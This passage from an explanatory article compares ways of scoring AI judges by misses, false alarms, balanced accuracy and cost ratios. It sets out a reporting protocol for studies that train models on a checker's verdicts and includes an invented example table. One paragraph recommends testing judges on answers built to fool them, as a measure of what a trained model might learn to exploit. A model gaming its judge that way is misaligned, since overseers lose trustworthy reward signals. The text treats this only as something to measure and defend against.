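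Which judge is better depends on the relative costs of misses and false alarms. Compared with B, judge A prevents 16 misses but adds 64 false alarms, so the two break even when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy favours A because it weights a miss 917/83, or about 11, times as heavily as a false alarm. B is the better choice for someone who considers a miss only three times as bad.

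Collot and colleagues, however, want to compare how often several models violate a policy. A judge shrinks the measured difference between two models to J times the true difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy selected the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. This is a good reason to use balanced accuracy when choosing a judge to compare models, but not when choosing one to decide which answers to release.

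Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a judge will train a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are less useful for predicting training results. In another study, a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised scoring models but trained better models. A checker far more accurate than a common rule-based one improved training results by only 0.8 points.

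### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models on a checker's verdicts. It requires studies to report either both error rates or J, with an interval, measured on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. J alone is not enough for readers who want to apply their own costs. The strict and lenient judges compared earlier have the same J, but when half of the answers are correct, the strict judge has the lower cost at any cost ratio above 1 and the lenient judge has the lower cost at any ratio below 1.

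The simplest remedy is to publish how many correct and how many wrong answers the judge accepted and rejected. Readers can calculate both rates, their intervals and every score in the table above from those four counts. A study that compares two judges on the same answers should also report how often both judges made the same error, because the interval for the break-even ratio depends on it.

Researchers need to report the base rate separately if they chose how many correct and wrong answers to test. The protocol partly covers this by asking for the true reward alongside the training reward, since the average true reward is the base rate when rewards are 1 or 0. The protocol also recommends breakdowns by category, which let readers with harder or easier questions use the rates that fit their questions.

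Researchers should also state the threshold, and give both rates at several thresholds if the judge produces a score. Rates measured at a threshold suited to a cost ratio of 1 are of little use to a reader whose ratio is 20. Under the protocol, researchers also report the judge's version and settings and the share of its replies that contain no valid verdict. They should say how they counted those replies, since treating them as rejections raises the false rejection rate and dropping them can hide a problem. The protocol also requires testing AI judges on answers designed to fool them. Those results belong in a separate row because they show what a model might learn to exploit, not how often the judge currently errs.

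An entry for format A might look like this, with invented figures and 95% intervals:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 300 (7–14%) | 75 of 300 (20–30%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 90 of 300 (25–35%) | 90 of 300 (25–35%) |
| Base rate, from 1,000 random answers | 50% (47–53%) | 70% (67–73%) |

If format B still accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones at the end, both of its measured error rates are now lower than A's. A reader with a cost ratio of 5 would have chosen A from the first column but should choose B from the second.
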